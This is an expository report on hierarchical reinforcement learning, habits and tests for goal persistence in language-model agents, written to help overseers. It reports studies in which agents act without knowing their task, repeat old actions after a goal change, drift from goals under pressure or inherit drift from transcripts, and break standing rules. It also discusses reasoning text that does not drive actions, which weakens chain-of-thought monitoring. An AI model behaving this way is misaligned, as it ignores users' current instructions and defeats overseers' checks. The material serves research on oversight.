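V(s′) depends on what the agent can still achieve from s′, so it changes with the top-level objective. The subgoal value g(s′) is a score that someone has assigned to stopping in s′. In the four rooms, Sutton and colleagues gave each hallway option a score of 1 for reaching its own hallway and 0 for ending up anywhere else outside the room. Other designs also replace the rewards along the way. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which a high-level "manager" receives the task reward, while a low-level "worker" receives a separate reward for progress towards its current subgoal.

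Subgoal rewards give an agent feedback sooner and let it learn about several subgoals from the same experience. The resulting subroutines are also easy to reuse, because each one runs without reference to the agent's larger goal. This independence becomes a problem when a subgoal no longer serves that goal.

A warehouse robot might have a subroutine for carrying parcels to the loading bay, with a reward of 10 for reaching the bay minus 1 for each step. Suppose the customer cancels the order when the robot is five steps from the bay, so the parcel has to go back to its shelf. Carrying on would waste ten steps for the warehouse, five to the bay and five back to where the robot is now. But under the subroutine's reward, carrying on would add 10 − 5 = 5 and stopping would add 0.

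If the robot's weights are fixed, a subroutine trained on the overall reward might also keep delivering the parcel after a cancellation, particularly if no order was ever cancelled during training. If developers retrained the robot with cancelled orders, and it could observe the cancellations, that subroutine would learn to turn back, but one trained on the subgoal reward would still learn to deliver the parcel. Developers would have to change the subgoal reward or give the top-level policy a way to stop the subroutine.

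A subroutine that persists in this way may be goal-directed rather than habitual. If someone blocked the usual aisle and the robot found another way to the bay, it would be goal-directed about its subgoal while ignoring the top-level objective. An overseer should therefore check which level of the agent any persistent behaviour belongs to.

### Describing what each level should do

Designers can also reward the choice of subtask, or option, separately from how the agent carries it out. Qian and colleagues define a reward function for each. The high-level reward, r_H(o⁻, s, o), depends on the previous option o⁻, the situation s and the next option o, so designers can use it to favor some orders of subtasks over others. The low-level reward, r_L(s, o, a), depends on the situation, the current option and the action a, so the same action can earn a high reward during one subtask and a low one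 during another.

A rescue robot might need to look for survivors before fetching supplies, and to drive slowly while searching but quickly while fetching. An ordinary reward depends only on the situation and the action, so it can't favour slow driving for one subtask and fast driving for the other when the robot is in the same corridor. Qian and colleagues proved that rewards at two levels can express strictly more than a single reward of this kind. They then used language models to turn written descriptions of the desired behaviour into both rewards, and the resulting agents were better at completing their tasks and following the descriptions.

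This method suits requirements that developers can state before training and stay fairly stable afterwards. It could help with a foreseeable change, such as a cancelled order, if the description covered it and the agent could observe it. An unforeseen change would still require retraining. The designs also keep a reward for completing each subtask, so the agent still has an incentive to finish, alongside any incentives the description adds.

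### When it is safe to interrupt

The top-level policy doesn't have to wait for an option to stop. At each step it can compare the value of carrying on, Q(s, o), with the value of choosing again, V(s), and interrupt the option if

Q(s, o) < V(s)

Sutton and colleagues proved that, from every starting situation, an agent that interrupts its options only under this condition does at least as well on average as it would without interrupting. It does strictly better from any starting situation that gives it some chance of interrupting.

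To see why, suppose an agent may interrupt only its current option and afterwards behaves exactly as before. Its behavior changes only if it meets the condition for interrupting, and at that point its expected return rises from Q(s, o) to V(s). The interruptible version of the option is therefore at least as good as the original. The same argument applies to each later option.

The result holds for any set of options, provided that the next situation and reward depend only on the current situation and action, and that the top-level policy chooses based only on the current situation. If an option's behaviour depends on what has happened since it started, the agent must include that history when it estimates the value of continuing. The agent need not interrupt at every opportunity, but the values of continuing and of interrupting must both be correct for its top-level policy and for the reward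 that currently matters.

Suppose an agent is three steps into a ten-step corridor, running an option that walks to the far end, when the goal moves back to the start. Each step has a reward of −1, with no discounting. If the option runs to its end, the agent takes the remaining seven steps and then ten steps back, so Q(s, o) = −17. If the agent chooses again and turns round, it reaches the goal in three steps, so V(s) = −3. Interrupting the option therefore saves 14 steps. If the agent had taken eight steps before the goal moved, interrupting would have saved only four, so interrupting saves the most when the goal changes early in a long option.

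The agent can turn around in the middle of the corridor only if it has an option for walking back that can start there. If that option's initiation set contained only the far end, the agent would have nothing better to choose.

The interruption rule also needs values for the new goal. If the agent's stored values still assume that the goal is at the far end, carrying on appears to take 7 steps, while returning to the start first appears to take 3 + 10 = 13. The agent compares these totals correctly and keeps walking. An interruption rule that relies on cached values can therefore be just as habitual as the option it is meant to stop.

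If an agent has stored a model of each option, including where the option ends, how long it takes and what penalties it incurs on the way, the agent can work out new values when only the goal has moved. This may take just a few rounds of calculation, as in the four-rooms example.

Interruption is useful even when the goal stays the same. In one of Sutton and colleagues' simulations, an agent crossed an open space using options that each led to a landmark. It took 600 steps when it had to reach each landmark before choosing again, and 474 when it could switch options before reaching one. The best possible route took 425. In another simulation, the agent had to move a mass from rest at one point to rest at another. One option brought the mass to a stop halfway, and another took it the rest of the way. Switching before the mass had stopped cut the time from more than 200 steps to 121.

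The guarantee does not cover an agent whose values are wrong. If its estimates fluctuate, it may turn back and forth in the corridor and arrive later than if it had kept going. The rule also accounts for the harm of leaving work half finished only if the agent's values do. A coding agent that stops in the middle of moving a database could do more damage than one that completes an unwanted move.

### Choosing again at every step

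A simpler design has the agent choose a subtask afresh at every step, without first checking that this is worthwhile. Liu and Jing (2026) analyse this design in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. A semi-Markov agent makes decisions only when a subtask ends, which happens at irregular intervals. Liu and Jing distinguish two losses that this commitment can cause. The agent may lose reward because it cannot abandon a subtask that is running, and it may lose more because it learned to choose subtasks on the assumption that it would have to finish them.

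In a small grid world, they calculated how many steps an agent would need on average under each combination of training and use.

| How the agent learned to choose subtasks | Must finish each subtask in use | Chooses again at every step in use |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting to finish each one | 12 | 11 |
| Expecting to choose again at every step | 14 | 8 |

Letting the first agent choose its subtask again at every step saved only one step, and training it to work that way saved three more. This is plausibly because an agent that can't abandon a subtask learns to avoid any that might go badly halfway, even if they are usually the fastest.

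The worst result, 14 steps, came from an agent that had learned to rely on reconsidering its choice partway through a subtask but then had to finish every subtask it started. A developer could cause this by accident, for example by making an agent reconsider less often to save computation. An overseer should therefore check whether the agent reconsiders as often in use as it did in training.

Liu and Jing also identify when constant reconsideration is safe. In a hierarchy with two levels, choosing again at every step does no harm if the policy that chooses subtasks is already the best one for the way the agent was running before. With more levels, it is safe if the upper level can directly choose anything the levels below it can choose. Otherwise, constant reconsideration can make the agent perform worse, because the lower levels may be pursuing different rewards from the upper one. Sutton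 and colleagues' rule avoids this problem by interrupting a subtask only when the comparison shows that switching is better.

Reconsidering too often can also interfere with learning. If the agent keeps abandoning a subtask before it earns the reward, it gets little experience of completing it. Liu and Jing therefore suggest letting the agent finish subtasks while it collects experience, but training it towards choices that it can revise at every step once it is in use. Their analysis concerns chance events within a fixed task, such as a slip that leaves the agent somewhere unexpected. When the goal changes, reconsidering more often won't be enough, because the agent also needs new values.

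### Habits as sequences that a planner selects

Some psychologists think that human and animal habits have a similar structure. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) propose that a habit is a sequence of actions that a goal-directed process selects as a unit. For example, someone who decides to eat at a restaurant across the road starts a habitual sequence of walking to the crossing, looking left and crossing, and chooses again only on the other side. In most theories of arbitration, planning and habit instead compete to control every action, including looking left.

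On this account, a habit is even less flexible than an option, because its actions follow a fixed order regardless of what happens in between, while an option's policy reacts to each new situation.

Dezfouli and Balleine tested the idea on 15 people with a version of the two-step task in which the first key press brought up one of two slot machines and the second played it. Suppose someone pressed left, then right, and won. On the next trial they press left again, but the other machine appears. If they are choosing one action at a time, they should consider which key is better on this machine. If they have started "left, right" as a unit, they will press right anyway.

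People tended to repeat the second action on the other machine only when they had won on the previous trial and had also repeated the first action. A win alone did not have this effect, so people had not just come to prefer the winning key on every machine. In a later review, *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) report that people made the second response in less than 379 milliseconds when it completed a rewarded sequence, and in more than 437 milliseconds when it did not.

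These results suggest another explanation for choices that look model-free in the two-step task. After a win, a planner that treats "left, right" as a single action will value that sequence more, whichever machine appeared in between. So it will press left again even after a rare transition, without having cached a value for pressing left.

On this account, a planner choosing a sequence considers the outcome of the whole sequence but not the outcomes of the individual actions in it. Devaluing the final outcome can therefore make the agent stop choosing the sequence, but devaluing an intermediate outcome should have no effect.

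Balleine and Dezfouli cite supporting evidence from rats. Ostlund and colleagues recorded whether the rats went straight to the food tray after each lever press, a pattern that suggests a practised sequence. Devaluing the food reduced pressing overall, but it had less effect on presses in these sequences than on isolated presses. The sequences made up a larger share of presses for the devalued food than for the food that was still valuable.

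This explanation depends on where the sequence ends. If a rat presses the lever, approaches the tray and eats, the food seems to come at the end, so devaluing it should reduce pressing. Balleine and Dezfouli suggest that after long training the sequence may continue beyond the food, with the rat leaving the tray and turning back to the lever. That is possible, but unless researchers establish where the sequence starts and ends before devaluing the food, the theory can explain either result.

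Morris and Cushman (2019) raise another challenge in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* They accept that people plan with sequences but doubt that sequences explain everything. In the original task, every win led to the same picture of money, so people could learn that "left, right" produced money without noting which machine they had played. Morris and Cushman replaced wins and losses with rewards from −5 to 5, which encouraged people to treat each final choice on each machine as a separate end state with its own value. A planner choosing between sequences should then have aimed for the best end state and would no longer have looked model-free.

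In two experiments, people showed both the model-free pattern and signs of planned sequences. An agent could likewise have both kinds of habit, so finding one does not rule out the other.

### Habits that choose the goal

Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, describe how habit can also control the top of the hierarchy, selecting a goal that a planner then finds a way to achieve. The agent can then choose a goal quickly and stay flexible about how to reach it. Kool and colleagues give the example of someone who habitually checks the traffic before leaving work but may have to search through several radio stations to find a report.

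In experiments for the doctoral dissertation *Habits of thought*, Morris (2022) found more evidence of such habits. People kept setting themselves goals that had brought rewards, and options that had brought rewards kept coming to mind when they made decisions, even when they knew those rewards had no bearing on their current situation. Morris argues that these habits are useful because they limit planning to a few promising possibilities.

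The dissertation also includes a test of how people choose practised sequences of button presses. Participants appeared to choose the sequences only by planning, which agrees with Dezfouli and Balleine. A planner may therefore select a habitual sequence, and habit may also select the planner's goal. These arrangements are compatible, but they fail at different points when the goal changes.

When an agent chooses its goals out of habit, the habit is easy to overlook because the agent still pursues those goals flexibly. For example, an office assistant that has spent months booking the cheapest flights might be told to book the shortest journey. If habit still sets its goal, it may compare airlines, work around a cancelled connection and find a cheap fare. It adjusts to the results of each step, but judges them against the wrong goal. This failure resembles goal misgeneralization, and habit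 is the better explanation only if a familiar situation triggers the goal and practice makes it more likely to do so.

### Where to test and where to check

An overseer can distinguish these arrangements by changing the goal at different times and, separately, by blocking the usual route. The table lists the expected responses, assuming nothing interrupts a subroutine once it has started.

| Arrangement | Goal changes before the subroutine starts | Goal changes while it is running | Usual route is blocked |
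|---|---|---|---|
| A planner selects a fixed sequence of actions | Responds | Finishes the old sequence | Repeats the usual actions |
| A planner selects a subroutine that pursues its own subgoal | Responds | Continues to the old subgoal | Looks for another route |
| A habit selects a goal for a planner | Pursues the usual goal | Pursues the usual goal | Looks for another route |
| A planner reconsiders at every step | Responds | Responds | Looks for another route |

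These tests are straightforward when designers have built an agent from labelled options. Many networks have no such labels, so the overseer has to find out where a sequence begins and ends. Dezfouli and Balleine's experiment suggests a way to do this. Suppose an office agent usually searches for a customer's record and then approves a refund. The overseer lets it run the search but returns a record for which a refund would be wrong. In a second test, the agent starts with that record already open. If it approves the refund only after running the search itself, the search has probably triggered the approval as part of a sequence. For a fair comparison, the agent should have the same information about the customer in both tests.

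If a planner selects fixed sequences, the checks belong inside those sequences, especially before any step that the agent cannot undo. In the corridor example, an agent that checked the goal only at the halfway point would walk two more steps before turning round, and would reach the new goal in 7 steps instead of 17. Checking at every step would reduce this to 3. An overseer can therefore avoid most of the wasted steps with a few checks in a long routine. But where a single wrong action could do serious harm, the check has to come immediately before that action.

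A subroutine with its own subgoal needs a check that uses the top-level objective. The warehouse robot's subroutine has its own reward, which would always favour delivering the parcel, so the top-level policy has to compare continuing with stopping, using current values. Designers can also include a change of instruction in the termination condition, so that the option stops and the top-level policy chooses again. If the change turns out to be irrelevant, the agent can resume the same option, provided that the option's initiation set includes the state in which it stopped.

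Klissarov and colleagues point out that people can follow and correct a robot more easily through skills such as "reach the stairs" than through the forces at its joints. This makes the moment when an agent selects a skill a convenient time for human review. But a person who approves "carry the parcel to the bay" is approving it for the current circumstances, and has no reason to expect the robot to continue if the order is later cancelled.

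When habit selects the goal, interrupting the agent more often won't help. If the corridor agent stops after three steps and habit again selects the far end, it will keep walking there. The overseer has to check the goal against the current instruction before planning begins, and the check must not rely on the process that selected the goal. A test should change which goal is worth pursuing rather than block the route, since the agent can plan around a blocked route. Better planning could make the problem worse, because the agent will get around obstacles that would have stopped a simpler habit.

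## Testing language-model agents by changing the task

An overseer can run something close to a devaluation experiment on a language-model agent by editing one sentence of its prompt, because the agent can read that its goal has changed, whereas a rat has to learn that its food has lost its value. The result is easy to record but harder to interpret, because the prompt also contains a history of the agent's actions, which can influence what it does next.

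### A devaluation experiment for machines

In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber proposed the experiment that stays closest to the original procedure, but they have not run it. Suppose an agent learns that archiving a message earns blue tokens and forwarding one earns green tokens, and that it can exchange either colour for reward. One copy practises until it responds reliably, and an identical copy practises for far longer. The experimenter then makes green tokens worthless, either by telling both copies so or by silently giving no reward for them in a separate phase. In the test, messages arrive as before, but neither copy receives feedback. The experimenter repeats the test many times with each copy because a language model's output is partly random.

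If only the long-trained copy keeps forwarding messages, that points to habit. If the cause is instead a weak record of which action earns which token, both copies should keep forwarding messages about equally often.

Unlike a rat, a language model has read descriptions of habits, so it might reproduce the behaviour of a practised subject without having a habit. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a "told copy", which is not trained but reads the training history in its prompt. If the told copy also keeps forwarding, the description alone could explain the result. If it stops, practice has produced something that the description did not. This second conclusion requires a separate check that the told copy can use such a description, since a small model may be unable to.

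Schulz and Scheuber also note that an agent can solve a simple devaluation task in many ways, so they would give most weight to silencing the pathway between cue and response. An overseer may be unable to do that, but the behavioural part would still show whether practice makes an agent less responsive to a change of goal, which is most of what an overseer needs to know before using the agent.

### Acting without a task

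Liu and colleagues first removed the goal. They took 400 moments from recorded episodes: 150 from ALFWorld, 150 from ScienceWorld (a text-based simulation of school science experiments) and 100 from WebShop (a simulated online shop). They replaced every copy of the task with "xxxx" but kept the history of actions, the current observation and the available actions. The prompt invited the agent either to act or to ask the user a question. Five models each gave ten responses to every prompt.

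GPT-5.6-Sol, the most capable of the five, still acted in 81.3% of responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. Three smaller or older models from the Qwen family acted in at least 88% of responses in every environment.

The researchers then separated moments with an obvious next step from moments that left a choice open. For an agent that has picked up a phone and arrived at a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe. An agent that has only picked up the phone still has to choose where to take it. The table shows how often two of the models acted.

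| Environment | GPT-5.6-Sol, next step suggested | GPT-5.6-Sol, choice open | Qwen3-8B, next step suggested | Qwen3-8B, choice open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.7% | 28.9% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 60.2% | 1.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| WebShop | 100% | 89.2% | 96.4% | 87.8% |

GPT-5.6-Sol's behaviour depended heavily on the cue in two of the environments, while Qwen3-8B acted almost regardless of it. The comparison is not a true experiment, because the two kinds of moment also differ in other ways, such as how far the episode has progressed. The ALFWorld figures for open choices come from only 35 moments.

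An agent that acts without a task may be guessing what the task is rather than following a habit. Someone who watched an agent carry a phone to a safe would also guess that the phone belonged inside, and opening a safe does no harm if the guess is wrong. Some of the models carried on even after writing that they did not know the task.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues helps show how good such guesses are. They garbled the task instead of removing it, so that "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf", and let the agent ask for clarification throughout each episode. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol never asked, but it still succeeded in 90.0% of episodes, compared with 94.7% with the full task. In ScienceWorld, where the garbled task might omit which box an answer belonged in, its success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. It asked for no clarification in 59 of the 62 episodes that it completed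 with the full task but failed with the garbled one.

Guessing was therefore a reasonable strategy in ALFWorld but a harmful one in ScienceWorld. The "xxxx" test measures whether an agent will act without knowing its goal, which matters for oversight whatever the cause. It can't identify habits, because it doesn't compare behavior after brief and long practice, and it doesn't state a goal that the agent's action could violate.

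### Replacing one task with another

Task replacement gives the agent a clear goal that conflicts with the recorded action. Liu and colleagues built 458 such cases: 161 in ALFWorld, 125 in ScienceWorld and 172 in WebShop. In ALFWorld, the new task might name a different destination or require the agent to clean the object first. In WebShop, the new task changed only one option, such as the colour, so the recorded action was to select the old colour or to buy the product with that colour selected.

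The researchers replayed each case in the simulator to confirm that the recorded action suited the old task and violated the new one, and that an agent could still complete the new task from that point. They dropped any step that suited both tasks. None of the new tasks had appeared in training.

They gave each case to the model five times and measured action persistence across all the responses. The model never saw the outcome of its response, so it couldn't learn from it, as in an extinction test. The researchers repeated the measurement as they trained seven openly available models on demonstrations, with 800 updates of eight examples each. The table gives persistence before and after training for four of them.

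| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

Persistence rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, all except Qwen3-4B in WebShop. Part of the rise could come from formatting, since an untrained model may not write its action in the required form, and the researchers counted unreadable responses as not persisting. But persistence also rose between update 20 and update 800 in the same 20 combinations. Ministral-8B's persistence in ALFWorld, for example, rose from 14.0% to 55.0% over that period.

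Reinforcement learning has this effect too. When Liu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B, the model's persistence rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld, from 0.5% to 2.6% in ScienceWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. It also produced a strong effect in the one combination where imitation had not.

During training, the models' attention also shifted from the words of the task toward the current observation. Attention is the weight that a network gives to each earlier word when it produces the next one. This shift is indirect evidence, because information about the task can also reach the response through words that come after the task.

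Robot experiments support Guo and colleagues' explanation that an agent learns to ignore its goal when it encounters each situation with only one goal. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), researchers kept a robot's starting position fixed and replaced its instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene. In one set, ten tasks shared a single scene, so the instruction was the only clue to what the robot should do. In the other set, every task had its own arrangement of objects, and the control program they tested ignored the instruction.

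### What repeating the old action can mean

A habit would produce persistence that grows with practice, but features of the test could also produce it. The agent may be inferring its goal from the old history, because in training the history always agreed with the task and the agent never had to decide which to trust. If so, the remedy would be to make clear which takes priority.

Training on demonstrations also makes the demonstrated actions more likely in general. If an untrained model rarely takes the recorded action even under the original task, it can rarely persist with it under a new one. Persistence could then rise after training simply because the model has learned to do the original task.

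A successful replay also doesn't show that the model itself could have completed the new task. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all three environments together and compared its responses with one next step that would have worked. In WebShop, 78% of responses matched that step and 11% repeated the old action. The agent clearly could change an option, so habit plausibly explains the 11%. In ALFWorld, only 13% matched the workable step and 7% repeated the old action. The remaining 80% could include other workable steps as well as mistakes.

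The test also measures only the next action, so a mistake the agent could still undo, such as putting the phone in the drawer, counts the same as one that ends the task, such as buying the wrong colour.

Experiments that follow an agent to the end of the new task can give less worrying results. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) changed the instruction while a simulated robot was already moving, in 30 cases for each of ten control programs. When given the new instruction from the start, the programs completed the new task in 77% to 100% of cases. When the instruction changed mid-motion, success was 9.4 percentage points lower on average, but the robot finished the old task instead in only 4 of the 38 failures. Most of the failures therefore weren't persistence, and an experimenter who recorded only success would have overestimated the role of habit.

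At the other extreme, the robot in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) made nearly the same movements when researchers replaced its instruction with "xxx". When they removed the object it usually picked up, it reached for the object's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. No sensible guess about the user's wishes explains that. A failure of vision might explain it, but it seems simpler to suppose that the familiar scene triggered the movement.

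I think there is good evidence that training made the language models less responsive to the task, but only moderate evidence that habit is the reason. The most useful missing comparison would put the same model in the same physical situation after a history that fits the new task.

### Persistence from training and from the conversation

An agent can also develop a habit during a single conversation, without any change to its weights. Schulz and Scheuber suggest testing for this by opening a new conversation with nothing carried over. A habit that depends on the earlier conversation will disappear, while one stored in the weights will remain. The overseer also has to clear any notes the agent saved for itself, because they could carry the habit into the new conversation.

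Some studies have isolated the effect of the conversation history. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents in identical states with shorter and longer records of their earlier actions. Agents with longer records imitated their own earlier responses more. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models given a new instruction stayed close to their previous answer, and did so just as closely whether the earlier conversation had been of high or low quality. The lack of difference is more worrying than the closeness itself, because staying close to a good answer is often right.

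Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, studied how such routines respond when conditions change. Agents scheduled meetings with several interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which worked reliably at any time. Partway through the session, the reliable group changed without warning, in some runs to a group that had never worked before. In control runs, it stayed the same. The table shows the share of turns in which an agent did not use the reliable group at all.

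| Model | No change | Change to a new group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6% | 34% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19% | 57% |

Judging by the control runs, about a third of Gemini's missed turns would probably have happened without the change. Ye also added an instruction to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch after a failure. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek then used the new group in every turn, but the other two models improved little or got worse. So an instruction in the prompt may override a routine formed during a conversation, depending on the model. Because Ye changed what the tools did but not the goal, the experiment is closer to a contingency test than to devaluation.

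In Liu and colleagues' cases, the persistence could have come from the model's training on similar episodes or from the old history in its prompt. An overseer can separate these effects by testing copies of the model from before and after that training, each with and without the history. When the history is removed, the prompt should still state the facts the agent needs, such as that the agent is holding a phone and standing at a drawer.

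| Which copies repeat the old action | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Only the trained copy, with or without the history | A tendency in the weights that the present situation triggers |
| Only the trained copy, and only with the history | A tendency in the weights that the preceding actions trigger |
| Both copies, but only with the history | Imitation of the conversation, or a guess based on it |
| Both copies, with or without the history | Something older than this training, or a misunderstood task |

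In the second row, a fresh start would make the behaviour disappear even though its cause is in the weights. The behaviour would return as soon as the agent had repeated the opening steps of its routine. An overseer would expect this from Dezfouli and Balleine's account of habits as sequences.

### Goals that drift over a long conversation

Researchers have also studied goal drift, in which an agent gradually abandons its goal over a long conversation. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had language models manage shares for an imaginary investment firm. The agent's goal, set in its standing instructions (the system prompt), might be to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In some runs, the agent then received news and emails favouring profit. In others, it first had to pursue profit as a means to its real goal, and then return to cutting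 emissions.

The researchers scored drift as

drift = share invested in line with the goal in a baseline run − the same share in the test run

with negative results counted as 0. An agent that invested 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test would score 0.2. They scored separately any failure to sell the shares left over from the profit phase.

All four models drifted in at least some conditions, and generally drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases across 240 runs. The models tended to drift more by keeping the old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

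To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so the distance between the instruction and the decision was probably not the main problem. When they replaced the agents' earlier responses with random strings, the agents failed more often as the number of strings grew. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past responses, but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

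In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. All but GPT-4o mini kept to their goal almost perfectly through 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers then gave the models a transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally adopted the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the experiment. The newer models had never practised the wrong behaviour, so a habit from their own training cannot explain why they adopted it. If an overseer replaces a drifting agent with a better one but hands over the full transcript, the new agent may continue the drift.

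Another of their tests comes close to task replacement. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to require lower emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons before answering mostly switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. Messages in the later rounds also contained arguments for profit, so the history was not the only influence drawing the agents back to the old goal.

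The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put patients in order, most of the same models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure.

Training and conversation can jointly affect whether an agent follows a rule. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. Comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule favoured speed over repeated security checks, GPT-5 mini broke it increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth request. When the rule favoured security, the model resisted similar pressure to break it. The researchers conclude that agents more readily abandon rules that oppose values they hold strongly, and that this effect grows over a conversation.

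An overseer should not automatically count this as a failure. If the designers want security to take priority over a user's wish for speed, the agent was right to break the rule, but it should have done so at the first request instead of the ninth.

### Comparing an agent with the best possible route

Tests of goal-directedness can also measure how well an agent pursues a goal that stays the same. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested how GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, found its way through grids of walls and open squares, and compared each move with the shortest routes to the goal. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to performance, so the agent wasn't relying on fixed responses to particular layouts.

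The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key became worthless, much like the food in a devaluation experiment. The agent ignored it in most runs but still picked it up in 17%, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key attracts the agent even when it has no use, but we can't tell whether practice caused this without comparing copies of the model trained for different lengths of time.

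They also used probes to reconstruct the agent's internal map of the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed map. Many apparent lapses may therefore have been sensible moves based on mistaken beliefs.

Everitt and colleagues found that models kept roughly the same ranking on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Persistence seems less stable. After training on demonstrations, Qwen3-4B persisted more than Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld but less in WebShop. Everitt and colleagues' score measures how fully an agent uses its skills for one goal, so an agent could score well and still respond badly to a new goal. A high overall score therefore can't replace tests that change the goal in situations where habits are likely.

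### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose an overseer has 100 recorded situations and gives each a new task that makes the recorded action unsuitable. Sampling the agent five times per situation gives 500 responses. The agent repeats the recorded action in 2% of responses before training and 20% after. The other rows of the table are controls, and all the figures are invented.

| Test | Before training | After training |
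|---|---|---|
| New task, old history: repeats the old action | 10 (2%) | 100 (20%) |
| New task, old history: gives no readable action | 150 (30%) | 10 (2%) |
| Original task, old history: takes the recorded action | 200 (40%) | 450 (90%) |
| New task, history that fits it: takes a suitable action | 250 (50%) | 400 (80%) |
| New task, facts but no history: repeats the old action | 5 (1%) | 40 (8%) |

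Formatting explains very little of the rise. Among readable responses, persistence rose from 3% (10 of 350) to 20% (100 of 490).

Learning the task explains a little more of the rise in persistence. The agent became 2.25 times as likely to take the recorded action when that action was right. If persistence had grown by the same factor, it would have risen from 2% to 4.5%. It rose to 20%, so most of the increase needs another explanation.

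The agent takes a suitable action in 80% of responses when the history fits the new task, so it usually has the skill. The overseer should still check which cases make up the other 20%. If 30 of the 100 persistent responses come from cases the agent fails even with a fitting history, those 30 may reflect a missing skill. The remaining 70, or 14% of the total, are better evidence of habit.

Without the old history, persistence falls from 20% to 8% of responses. The 8% comes from the weights and the present situation. The other 12 points depend on the history, but imitation alone doesn't explain them, because the untrained copy persisted in only 2% of responses when given the same history. Training must have made the agent more likely to continue the text it is given. To test whether practice under a single goal caused this, the overseer could train another copy for the same length of time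 with several goals in each situation. If that copy persists in only 4% of responses, the lack of variety in goals is the likely cause.

The five samples from each case are not independent. If they always agreed, the overseer would effectively have 100 observations, and the 95% margin of error on the 20% would be about 8 percentage points instead of 3.5. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole groups of related cases. Their margins still don't account for variation between training runs, so an overseer should train several copies where possible.

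Agents take different routes through the same task, so a change at the tenth step might come near the start of one agent's work and near the end of another's, making their results hard to compare. The web-browsing tests in *DynaRev* (2026) avoid this by introducing the new instruction only when the agent reaches a stage that any route to the original goal must include.

Finally, the overseer should look at how the 100 persistent responses are spread across the cases. If they come from 20 cases in which the agent repeats the old action all five times, the overseer knows which situations to fix or avoid. If they come from one lapse in each of the 100 cases, any situation might produce the old action about one time in five, and testing each case only once would have missed the problem in most of them.

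## Checking whether written reasoning drives the action

Before each action, many language-model agents write a chain of thought, which is text in which they work out what to do. An overseer can read this text, or have another model read it, and stop an action that follows from a bad plan. This works best when the action depends on the text. If a familiar situation triggers the action instead, the agent may write carefully about the user's goal without the text affecting what it does.

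The cellphone agent restated its new task correctly and then repeated the old action. Liu and colleagues trained agents on demonstrations with such restatements, and action persistence still rose between update 20 and update 800 in all three environments. A monitor could have caught the cellphone agent's error by noticing that its action contradicted its text. When the text and action match, only an experiment can show whether the text affected the action.

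### Acting with and without reasoning

The basic test compares two actions from the same prompt. In one run, the model reasons and then acts. In the other, the experimenter starts the model's response with the marker that introduces an action, so the model has to name one without reasoning first. If the two actions often differ and the reasoned one is better, the reasoning is useful. If they agree, the reasoning may have confirmed a good first guess, or it may have had no influence.

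In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test at intervals during training. (Jingyu Liu also led the study on task replacement.) Their models learned household tasks, school science experiments and the use of software tools from demonstrations that included reasoning. Throughout training, the accuracy of direct and reasoned actions rose by about the same amount.

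Suppose, with invented figures, that training raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 80% when it writes out its reasoning and from 40% to 70% when it doesn't. The gain is 30 points in both cases, but someone who saw only the results with reasoning might conclude that the model had learned to reason better.

The gap also stayed flat on tasks the models had not trained on. When GPT-5.4 compared the two actions in the same situation, it rated the reasoned one higher about as often late in training as early on. So reasoning helped throughout training, but its contribution did not grow.

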